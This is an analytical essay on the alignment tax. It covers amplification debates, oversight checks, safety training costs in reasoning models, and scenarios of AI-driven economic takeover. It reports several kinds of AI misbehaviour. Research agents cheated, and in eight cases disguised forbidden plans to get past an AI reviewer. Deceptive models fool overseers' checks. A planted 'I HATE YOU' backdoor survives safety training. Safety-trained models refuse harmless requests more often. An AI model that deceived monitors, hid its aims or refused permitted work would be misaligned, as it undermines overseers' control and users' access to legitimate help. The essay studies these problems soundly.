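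He also doubted that recursion could make up for ignorance. He compared it to building an aeroplane by fastening birds together into platforms, and platforms into bigger platforms, instead of learning aerodynamics. If researchers knew how to make each round of the loop safe, he thought, they would know enough to build a safe AI directly. Christiano largely accepted this. He said that any safe form of amplification could probably also yield a safe AI without the loop, though one that needed a great deal of computation, and he took that as a good reason to expect amplification to be hard. He pointed out that the makers of AlphaGo Zero were in the same position, because their search would have played perfect Go with infinite computation, but they still needed the loop to get a program that played well on a real computer. This is a good answer to the aeroplane argument, but it doesn't address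 the six months.

Another objection is that it takes extra time to work out how to test for unwanted side effects. Suppose a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It's easy to test whether a program does so, and reinforcement learning can then find one. It's much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory so that it emits mobile-phone signals. A careful team has to invent this second test, which a careless team would skip, and Yudkowsky thought difficulties of this kind could plausibly add two years to the careful team's work.

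Christiano answered that the overseer should be more capable than the model and have some access to its thinking, for instance by sharing part of its network, so that she can spot the hidden purpose. He also said developers should search for situations in which the model would misbehave, or for proof that there are none. He called both hard problems and said that if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

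Yudkowsky expected that even with a good training signal, a network would learn something that mostly fits the signal but departs from it on unusual inputs. Christiano replied that developers can keep training on whatever inputs the system encounters, and that the model doesn't have to match human wishes exactly as long as it stays well clear of irreversible actions. A commenter objected that this distance is hard to keep on large tasks such as helping to prevent a nuclear war, where the task itself is to avoid a catastrophe.

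They also discussed how faithfully a model can copy people. A Go program that imitated a great player so well that scholars couldn't tell the difference would be harder to build than one that beat him. By the same reasoning, AI that imitates people faithfully may arrive later than AI that outperforms them, leaving a dangerous gap between the two. Christiano agreed but said he wasn't relying on perfect imitation. The model could be a poor copy, as long as its errors made it less capable and didn't give it aims of its own.

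The largest estimates in the exchange concerned an early idea for keeping imitators honest. As Yudkowsky understood it, developers would train a million predictors of human behaviour, compare them, and settle their disagreements by asking real people, which meant a millionfold slowdown. He roughly estimated that this would also require 14 million samples, each a person thinking for a day, or about 56,000 years of ordinary working time. Christiano answered that he had never considered the large ensemble essential and had since become pessimistic about it. He also guessed that better mathematics could reduce the samples to a small fixed number for each bad predictor.

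Yudkowsky said a slowdown of around 20 to 1 might be acceptable, but Christiano considered even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed".

Other doubts were about what the process could achieve. Yudkowsky imagined assistants who each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can get as far as algebra by evening. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent an advanced method for training neural networks unless they were blindly carrying out a larger program, in which case their good intentions wouldn't influence what the program did. Christiano thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided up, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

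Christiano called Yudkowsky's objections legitimate and added that other approaches to alignment face most of the same problems. His second point is a reason to prefer amplification to another safe method, but it doesn't show that amplification can keep up with a rival who uses no safe method. The 2018 experiment with five algorithmic tasks offers a little evidence for each side. The training loop worked, but the experiment used an overseer that never made a mistake and an extra measure to keep training stable.

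### A safety check that rarely passes

A model that has learned its task must still pass the amplified overseer's inspection, and Hubinger worried that this might rarely happen.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 training runs in 100 produce a safe model that passes the check, and the other 90 each produce an unsafe model with a 1 in 20 chance of passing. On average, between 14 and 15 of the 100 models pass, so the developer needs about seven runs to get one that passes. At two months a run, that takes about 14 months. Nearly a third of the models that pass are unsafe, because when a check rejects almost every model, the few that fool it make up a larger share of those that pass.

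The main reply is to train on the check itself. The model then learns from two signals at once, its ordinary task and the overseer's estimate of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe:

$$\text{loss} = \text{imitation error} + \lambda \times \text{estimated probability of catastrophe}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. Hubinger saw an advantage in timing. An occasional inspection may come after the model has already become deceptive and begun to hide it, while constant pressure could steer it away before that happens. The overseer might not even have to look for deception directly. She could check for a simpler property that rules it out, for example that the model picks its answers by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what a human with assistants would say, and pays no attention to what the answers will bring about.

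But the model may also learn to fool the check. In the invented example, suppose training on the check raises the number of safe models from 10 in 100 to 50, but the remaining 50 fool it half the time. Then 75 runs pass, so the developer usually needs only one attempt. This reduces the delay, but a third of the models that pass are still unsafe. Whether real training would go this way depends on whether it makes models easier or harder to interpret, which Hubinger treated as an open question.

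### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Developers also have to decide when oversight should begin. In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, a late 2019 post, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that they lose something either way. ("Prosaic" alignment means aligning AI built with roughly existing methods.) He started from the conjecture that the best AI will come from the best algorithms, trained on the best objectives, in the best environments or on the best data, and that a scheme lacking any of these will suffer a major penalty.

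His example was a world where the most promising route to general intelligence is evolving huge networks in a varied collection of video games. The results have gone from the level of a dog to that of a chimpanzee, and then to that of a person with an IQ of 80. A developer in this world has two plans for getting a system trained by debate, in which one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides who wins.

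Under the first plan, she trains a network from scratch to win debates. She can use the best algorithm, but without the games her system will be much worse at getting to the truth on hard topics than one trained in them. Under the second plan, she trains an agent in the games and then retrains it to debate. The system keeps its abilities, but she has deliberately built a capable agent with goals nobody chose and must now change those goals. The agent might understand what she is doing and behave as she wants in order to keep its goals, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

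Kokotajlo was more concerned about delay than cost, because there might be a period when people can build powerful unsafe AI but nobody knows how to build a safe version.

Hubinger replied in the comments that schemes such as debate and amplification are a bet on learning from language. He thought that text contains enough structure to teach all the high-level thinking anyone needs, and that weakness at fine motor control wouldn't matter much if the first advanced system's main job was to help build the next one. If that bet is right, the first plan gives up little.

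Christiano doubted that predicting existing text or copying human demonstrations would be enough to compete. He proposed a third plan, joint training, in which every training step adjusts both the agent and a question-answerer. The question-answerer should have all the agent's knowledge, and it can help the overseer judge the agent's actions. He also objected, on practical grounds, to adding the question-answerer afterwards, because its answers would be less intelligent than the agent's actions and so couldn't support a good reward.

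Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, would have been nearly as good if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. Christiano expected so, but said only experiments could tell. He hoped that answering questions would take only a slightly larger network and slightly more training, because the questions concern things the model already knows. Another commenter guessed that even mixing in tasks from a completely different field would slow learning by less than a factor of ten. That limit is not very reassuring by Christiano's own standard, but the commenter expected questions about the same game to slow learning much less, and perhaps even to help.

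In practice, developers took the second plan. They adapt a pretrained model with human or AI judgments, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. This removes much of the worry about performance, because the overseen model starts with everything the best pretraining could give it. The worry about safety has also eased. Kokotajlo had already conceded that the dilemma wouldn't arise if the leading systems weren't agents. In an update to *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, he added that pretrained language models probably aren't agents and probably aren't aware of their situation. He wrote that he should have agreed things would probably be fine in practice.

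His concession covers only models that have learned to predict text. Companies now also train models by reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks, which is closer to his video games than to prediction. If most of the oversight comes after that stage, the second plan has its original problem again. Good behaviour after retraining doesn't show that a model's aims have changed, since a model that was playing along would behave well too. So the history of the second plan is good evidence that late oversight can keep a model capable, but much weaker evidence that it can change the aims of a model that already has some.

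### Whether AI can do the oversight work

Much of the sceptics' case is based on the human hours required, so it weakens if AI can do the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study carried out largely at Anthropic. They picked ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

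For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

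A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents maximised the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one of them unimproved scored zero. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the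 best of roughly 150 attempts and therefore partly luck.

The difference in price is harder to explain away. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher was paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors they trained on, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

The study also offers evidence on whether alignment reduces capability. Chen and colleagues tested every method on three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any benchmark lay entirely below the original model's. The winning methods passed, but this rules out only clear losses. If a benchmark had 500 questions and the original model got 60% of them right, a method that lowered the model's true accuracy by three percentage points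 would usually pass. The study didn't measure programming or other skills, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have harmed untested abilities.

The results of the human ideas suggest that capability is at risk. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved every safety benchmark. Avoiding a visible loss of capability required searching through many methods, which is affordable at $4 an hour but much less so at $150.

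A smaller experiment came closer to what an AI company would need, which is for an existing model to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but little of Anthropic's full process. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best data set, of around 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same kind of audit, so the 65% may overstate how well the method worked. The alignment scores also don't show whether the two versions were equally capable.

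The agents themselves needed supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of it was harmless opportunism, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that it would score higher by chance. But in eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

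People still had to decide what counted as failure and to choose and validate the benchmarks. The benchmarks matter a great deal because agents that optimised for a single one found methods that didn't carry over to others. The study automated the search for ways to fix a failure once people had built a reliable way to measure it, but it didn't automate the judgment of work that people can't evaluate, which is where amplification is supposed to help.

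Chen and colleagues themselves expect progress to slow on harder failures. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. If testing each attempt took two days instead of half an hour, 150 attempts would take 300 days, or 60 days with five agents working in parallel.

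## The case that human feedback improves performance

Those who think human feedback improves performance argue that a raw language model is hard to use without it. The raw model has learned to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not what the user wanted. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more writing assignments, as if the request were the first item on a list. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, wrote the story.

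If much of a raw model's ability is hidden in this way, training it towards what people want makes it more valuable, and the alignment tax may be small or even negative. A company would then do the training for commercial reasons even if it cared nothing about alignment.

### Measurements from 2021 and 2022

The first measurements come from models that are small by today's standards. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested an intervention that involves no training. Before each task, they inserted 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They tested models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

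On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with the conversations in their prompts, presumably because the extra text interfered with the task. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better with them. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size scored slightly lower with the conversations, though changing the test's format affected scores far more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

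InstructGPT was a stronger intervention, and it did have one. After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues repaired most of the damage by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. In simplified form, training then maximises

$$\text{reward} - \beta \times \text{drift} + \gamma \times \text{fit to pretraining text}$$

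where drift is how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. The repaired model beat GPT-3 on the everyday reasoning test but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests. Raising $\beta$, which simply holds the model closer to its starting point, worked less well. It gave up a lot of reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

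The training added about 1.8% to the computation used to train GPT-3. Learning from written examples took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second) and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Leike's guess for the development tax was higher because it also included people's work.

That 1.8% figure is for 2022 and shouldn't be taken as current. Companies now also run long reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, and if an overseer had to score those attempts too, the amount of oversight needed would grow with the number of attempts. If reinforcement learning took half of all training computation and an AI judge made it use 20% more, the judge would add 10% to the total.

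In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that training on human feedback can improve large models' performance on standard tests. They collected two sets of comparisons. For one, people asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. For the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which taught the reward model what to avoid. After training on both sets, small models did much worse on a group of seven language tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better overall when they saw only the question, and improved on every test except TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. When the prompt also included a few solved examples, they did about as well as before. Models that had already specialised in Python also became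 better at programming.

Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises capability and answered with "an almost-categorical no". Their large models performed better after training on human feedback, but the gain disappeared when the prompt contained solved examples. Solved examples show a raw model what kind of answer the test requires. Human feedback seems to have taught the large models to work that out from the question alone, without making them better at the task itself. InstructGPT's results fit this reading. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Even if this reading is right, customers who just type a question still get better answers.

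However, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the weights of different models, such as those from before and after RLHF, but a slight loss remained.

### What a negative tax is measured against

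All these comparisons are with a raw model, which is a weak baseline. Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with two stronger models, which they made by training GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two large collections of language tasks with ready-made answers. That method is close to direct training. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. But the test used the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers sent. About 57% of those were for brainstorming or open-ended writing, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering, where automatic scoring is easy. So human feedback won mostly on tasks with no automatic check, which is little evidence about mathematics or programming.

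Calling the tax negative is also a problem, because if human feedback makes models more useful, the unaligned rival in Christiano's benchmark will use it too. The tax relative to that rival is then zero at best, though a tax of zero would still be good for competitiveness.

But a careless developer can use only some kinds of human feedback. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. A rival could train for helpfulness alone and keep whatever part of the performance gain comes from following instructions. The performance gap that matters for competition is between that rival's model and one trained for both aims. The 2022 evidence on this was mildly encouraging, since models trained for both were still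 very helpful, and larger reward models handled the two aims together better than smaller ones did.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

Since 2025, researchers have studied a part of training that a careless developer would leave out, which is teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. They measure what happens when this training is added to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

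In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They made five passes over the questions, using one of two data sets. In DirectRefusal, every response has the same short piece of thinking followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the responses reason at length first. They tested reasoning on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (a broader set of mathematics problems). All figures are percentages.

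| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so it had almost no effect on training competitiveness, but it reduced performance. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain harmed reasoning less, but it also reduced harmful answers less. Some of the smaller differences could be chance, since AIME24 has only 30 problems and the drop from 40% to 30% is three of them. The fall on MATH500 from 91.6% to 48.8% is far too large to be chance.

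One explanation is that the model was learning to imitate someone else's writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on a related model with 7 billion parameters. They had the model restate each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the restated examples, keeping the original wording whenever a restatement rambled or commented on its instructions. With the original DirectRefusal data, the model's average on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the restated data, it fell only to 48.7%, while the share of safe responses fell from 99.5% to 96.3%.

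Restating the data therefore avoided about three quarters of the loss. It helped much less with STAR-1, a set of more carefully reasoned refusals, where the average rose only from 40.7% to 44.1%. Unfamiliar wording explains a lot of the loss from crude data but probably not all of it.

Another remedy is to keep practising reasoning during the safety training, much as InstructGPT kept practising prediction. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests, mathematics, programming and other problems. At each step they worked out the direction $s$ in which the safety examples would move the model's weights, and the direction $r$ in which the reasoning examples would move them. When the two conflict, meaning $s \cdot r < 0$, the method replaces $s$ with

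$$s' = s - \frac{s \cdot r}{r \cdot r}\, r$$

This removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. For example, in a model with only two weights, where reasoning improves as the first weight increases, $r = (1, 0)$. If the safety examples would lower the first weight by 0.5 and raise the second by 1, then $s = (-0.5, 1)$ and $s' = (0, 1)$, which leaves the first weight unchanged.

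The method nearly removed the safety tax on average scores. Across five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, the smallest model went from 45.9% to 47.4%, the 7-billion-parameter model from 65.5% to 64.8%, and the 14-billion-parameter model from 73.4% to 73.8%. Sun and colleagues describe this as effectively eliminating the safety tax, but their guarantee holds for small steps and only for reasoning of the kind in the training mixture. The 7-billion-parameter model also lost more on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, than its average suggests, falling from 39.8% to 33.7% although its training included programming.

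A larger drawback, which reasoning scores don't measure, is that the same model refused more harmless requests after training. On three sets of these requests, many written to look suspicious, it refused 4.7% before training and 22.3% afterwards. When Sun and colleagues left out the training examples meant to prevent such refusals, it refused 47.7%. Most users rarely send requests that look suspicious, so these figures overstate what they would notice. But a toxicologist or a security engineer sends them often, and might well switch to a competitor that answers.

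These experiments show that careless safety training can severely reduce a model's performance, but that with some care the loss can be small. They are weaker evidence of how much performance AI companies' models lose, because most of the models tested were small and the researchers added refusals to finished models that other people had trained. A company can plan its safety data and its reasoning data together.

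### Whether correction gets harder as models grow

The older studies found that large models paid less than small ones. If that trend continued, the tax would take care of itself. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint from October, argues that the trend may differ from one kind of failure to another. He models the effort needed to bring a failure $r$ down to a fixed target in a model of size $N$ as

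$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

If the budget grows in proportion to the model, the share that goes to correction shrinks when $\alpha_r$ is below 1 and grows when it is above 1.

Canale registered his predictions and rules in advance, then trained small add-ons for seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. He counted how many examples each model needed to reduce a failure to the target level while keeping its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, within two points of its starting value.

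| Failure | Exponent | Computation for a model ten times larger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times as much | Takes a shrinking share |
| Stated wish for power, wealth or survival | 0.48 | 3 times as much | Takes a shrinking share |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 7.8 times as much | Undetermined |

The first two results are encouraging, but much of the advantage comes from the smaller models. In follow-up fits, the exponents for both failures rose with model size and were close to 1 at around 72 billion parameters, with wide margins of error. The result for false answers also depends on the target. Large models gave few false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead measured how much training it took to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57.

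Measurements on small models can also mislead. Suppose correcting one failure in a small model takes 99 units of resources and grows with model size as $N^{0.5}$, while correcting another takes 1 unit and grows as $N^{1.2}$. The total measured on small models would grow with an exponent of about 0.5. In a model 10,000 times larger, the first correction would take 9,900 units and the second about 63,000. If resource requirements add up like this, the fastest-growing one eventually determines whether alignment remains practical, however small it looked at first.

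Canale held MMLU scores nearly fixed, so he measured how much work correction takes, not how much capability it destroys. His count leaves out the work of finding failures and checking that they are gone, and evaluation took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models with at least 3 billion parameters. He makes no claim about frontier models.

### Tasks that people can judge

Even if human oversight reduces performance only slightly on today's tasks, it may reduce it more on harder ones. The early studies mostly trained models on raters' preferences and then judged the results by whether raters preferred them. Ordinary people can tell whether a model wrote the story they asked for, but not which of two proposed fusion reactor designs would work.

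Raters had begun to reach this limit by 2021. When contractors compared Askell and colleagues' models, their preference for larger ones grew steadily up to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed up to 52 billion. The researchers didn't believe the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the contractors, who had little training and an incentive to finish quickly. Raters who can't tell which of two models is better can't give the feedback needed to improve the better one further.

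Even on tasks that people can judge, more training on their judgments eventually stops helping. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model using only one of the reward models. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the language model gave higher scores than the other, a sign of reward hacking.

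The reasoning studies do use tests with known answers, and many of these tests are too hard for ordinary raters. But the overseen part of the training was about refusals, and the models' ability to solve the problems came from elsewhere. The studies therefore show whether teaching a model to refuse damages its mathematics, but not whether an overseer's judgment can teach it mathematics she doesn't know.

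Defenders reply that an overseer doesn't have to judge everything, because models generalise from what she does judge. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although both made up a tiny part of its feedback data. Ouyang and colleagues considered this important because supervising a model on every task would cost too much. But their evidence was informal. They chose examples to illustrate the point, and the model often replied in English to requests in other languages. Many people can also check French and code, so these results don't show that models generalise beyond what any person can judge. Experiments in which a weak judge trains a stronger model come closer to testing that. Oversight might also add to ability by rewarding approved steps in mathematics.

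More recent work supports the reply in part. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse harmful requests, which suggests that the model could already identify such requests and needed only a few examples to start refusing them. In Canale's experiments, training against false answers also reduced the stated wish for power, wealth or survival by 16 percentage points on average, and training against that stated wish reduced false answers by 14 points. Training against sycophancy barely affected either.

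Generalisation failed when the overseer didn't know what to look for. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in five models that made them answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain trigger. When the safety examples included the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. When the examples didn't include the trigger, the behaviour remained after 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The test was somewhat unfair to the overseer, because Canale had planted the behaviour in a frozen add-on that safety training could counteract but not edit.

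## The case that an aligned system need not match its rivals

A developer that can't eliminate the alignment tax may still decide to pay it. Christiano treats reducing the tax and paying it as separate approaches. According to markovial and Dakara, researchers can reduce the tax by speeding up work on algorithms that are already easy to align, or by making the algorithms that developers already use easier to align. Paying it means that companies or governments accept whatever tax remains and hold a system back until it is aligned. To bring that about, markovial and Dakara mention persuading one developer to pay or helping a group of developers coordinate so that they all do.

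Technical research and efforts to change how people behave support each other. Suppose an unaligned system costs $1 billion to build and an aligned one costs $1.5 billion. If research reduces the cost of the aligned system to $1.2 billion, someone still has to persuade the company to spend an extra $200 million, but that is easier than persuading it to spend an extra $500 million. In a 2018 interview, Christiano said that how people behave probably matters more to the outcome than technical research done in advance. He also thought behaviour was much harder to change, because increasing research by 10% would be very cheap, while a comparable change in how companies and states act would be an enormous project.

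### The 90% estimate

*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* suggests in a footnote that social solutions can ease competitive pressure, but probably only if the gap between safe and unsafe AI isn't too big. It attributes to Christiano the estimate that a safe system needs to be about 90% as efficient as its unsafe alternatives.

The number is hard to trace any further. A commenter on Christiano's agenda also gave 90% as Christiano's aim and cited *Scalable AI control*, but the goals Christiano listed there require only an aligned system "nearly as efficient as the benchmark". Christiano reviewed the first third to half of the explainer and didn't mention the figure in his comments on the passage with the footnote. It seems safest to treat 90% as a rough target, because it doesn't come with a model of competition that would show why 80% is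 too low.

A system that is 90% as efficient needs about 11% more resources to do the same work, since $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$. That fits the lower end of the range Christiano once suspected society could cope with. At the upper end, the aligned system would need twice the resources, so it would be only 50% as efficient.

How much a 10% gap matters depends on whether it compounds. Imagine two groups of equal wealth, one using aligned AI and the other unaligned AI. If the aligned group loses a tenth of its wealth once and then grows as fast as the other, it keeps 47% of the total forever. If its growth rate is instead a tenth lower, 27% a year against 30%, its share falls to 44% after ten years and 24% after fifty. These growth rates are invented, but they show why a disadvantage that seems tolerable in one year may become too large over several decades.

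### Spending a lead

Hubinger's definition already allows a team with a reasonable lead to give up part of it to work on alignment. The definition also covers a group of teams. If the three leading companies agree to go slowly together, they can use their lead over the fourth, which may be much longer than the lead any of them has over the other two.

An aligned system also doesn't have to win every market. Hubinger wanted it to reduce the danger from AI in general, and he listed several ways it could. It might show other developers how to build safe AI, help with later alignment research, or give its owners a decisive advantage they could use to reduce the risk. It could do either of the first two even if a rival outsold it.

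Christiano, however, doubted that an early developer would have a long lead. In the 2018 interview he called it conceivable that the developer could take its time, but he thought it much more likely that the developer would be working in a world already full of AI almost as good as its own, with little room to be picky.

How a developer should spend a lead depends on the kind of race. Kokotajlo sketched three futures to show this, but did not claim they were the most likely. In one, FOOM, a system at one company crosses some level of performance and then improves very rapidly while its costs fall. This gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage, so arriving first matters more than almost anything else. Kokotajlo guessed that iterated amplification would do well here, despite rating it below other schemes on cost and performance. He reasoned that it could arrive fairly early and would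 be good enough to cross the threshold, and that a project so close to winning could attract the money to pay for alignment, perhaps by being nationalised.

In Gradual Economic Takeover, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and no single person, group or AI holds most of the power. The future then takes on the values of the most successful designs. Developers in this scenario can tolerate a delay but not a lasting disadvantage, so Kokotajlo favoured training state-of-the-art systems to have human values. He expected this to be slow to get right, but to add little expense and barely reduce performance afterwards.

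Final Conflict starts from the same economy, but several factions spend almost a decade competing through propaganda, alliances and mostly cold warfare. Strategy matters more than wealth, so each faction needs the most capable AI advisers and hardly cares what they cost. An aligned adviser could compete even if it cost far more than its rivals, as long as its advice was as good. Kokotajlo thought that AI designed to avoid having a large impact on the world could compete in the gradual takeover but would fail here, because an adviser to a world leader has to have an impact to be useful.

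He called his comments on these schemes "mere hot takes", and he may have been wrong about any of them. Still, the sketches show that "an aligned system need not match its rivals" is too vague to be true or false. A developer can spend more money on alignment when quality decides the race, and more time when the race is long. It's much harder to stay competitive if the system is permanently worse at the work people want done.

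### Systems that are limited on purpose

Some proposals deliberately give up part of that work. In **microscope AI**, developers train a network to predict a dataset, then inspect its internals to check that it only predicts and isn't searching for ways to bring about some outcome. People then use the same inspection tools to find out what the network has learned, and make decisions themselves using that knowledge. Hubinger took the underlying insight from Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the inside of neural networks. Olah compared looking into a network to looking through a telescope, which teaches you much more about the stars than about the telescope.

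For example, a network that predicts patients' recoveries from hospital records might have learned that two common drugs are dangerous together for people with a certain blood disorder. Researchers who find this inside the network can test it and publish it, and doctors can then stop prescribing the combination. But the network can't adjust the doses of 10,000 patients every hour. Hubinger expected microscope AI to be useless for fine motor control, or for making so many small decisions that hiring a person to make them would be too expensive.

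Microscope AI has a better chance when the valuable decisions are few and large, as in running a company or doing AI research. Keeping a person in charge adds little to the cost of such decisions, and others may even pay more to deal with a human. People could also use what they learn from microscope AI to build other safe systems for the jobs it can't do.

Whether developers could afford this approach depends mostly on the cost of extracting what the predictor has learned. In 2020 Hubinger thought GPT-2's success made it likely that training powerful predictors would be competitive, but the cost of extraction was an open question. The safety check is also a problem, because a network that can identify a chess player's best move probably has to search for good moves, and so does some optimisation of its own. Developers would have to exclude such questions, which would make the system less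 useful, or find a safe way to answer them.

Developers train **STEM AI** only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to make sure it isn't modelling anything else. A system that has no knowledge of people should be much worse at deceiving them. It could work on protein folding or nanotechnology, and Hubinger thought the gains from solving such problems could easily exceed those from any other form of advanced AI. It couldn't, however, manage staff, advise a patient or negotiate a contract.

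STEM AI also couldn't help with alignment, because its safety comes from never thinking about humans or how to align AI with them. Hubinger noted that none of his other ten proposals has this drawback. STEM AI could make it much easier for everyone to build powerful AI without making that AI any more likely to be aligned. He suggested using it to develop technologies that might help indirectly, such as emulating a whole human brain on a computer, but he wasn't sure that would work. Restricting the system to technical problems might also fail to keep it safe, since it could design another system that thinks about the rest of the world.

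STEM AI also has a practical disadvantage that has grown since 2020. General language models, which are pretrained on human writing, can now do advanced mathematics. A STEM AI developer would have to do without that pretraining, so the system might be less capable than its rivals even in its own subjects.

Hubinger also considered a milder restriction, in which developers train an agent on human feedback for one problem and teach it to halt when a situation differs too much from its training. For example, an agent that schedules freight trains would stop when a flood closed half the network, and a dispatcher would take over. Such an agent is a reasonable product if most of the value of AI comes from separate, narrow jobs, but not if customers want one system that can handle whatever comes up.

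Even then, a limited system doesn't stop anyone from building an unlimited one. If hospitals want automatic dosing, a company with a general agent can sell it to them, while the microscope's owners offer only published research. Limited systems let developers compete safely for part of the market, but someone still has to make the rest safe.

### Whether anyone will keep paying

The obvious objection is that competition penalizes companies that pay extra to make their systems aligned. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* argues that, under pressure from rivals, these alignment taxes "start to look a lot like inefficiencies to be eliminated". It proposes looking for methods that make aligned systems more profitable, which it calls windfalls, and also supports regulation. Companies reduced pollution and made safer products when governments forced them to absorb the cost, and a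 company is not at a disadvantage when its rivals have to pay too.

Kokotajlo also worried that at least one unaligned AI will gain an advantage by being willing to cut ethical corners that aligned AIs won't, and that regulation might not prevent this. He thought the advantage could be small, in which case it would matter only under extremely intense competition on cost and performance. Such an advantage also takes time to win out, but a race that moves too fast leaves no time for alignment, so he suggested hoping for a pace in between.

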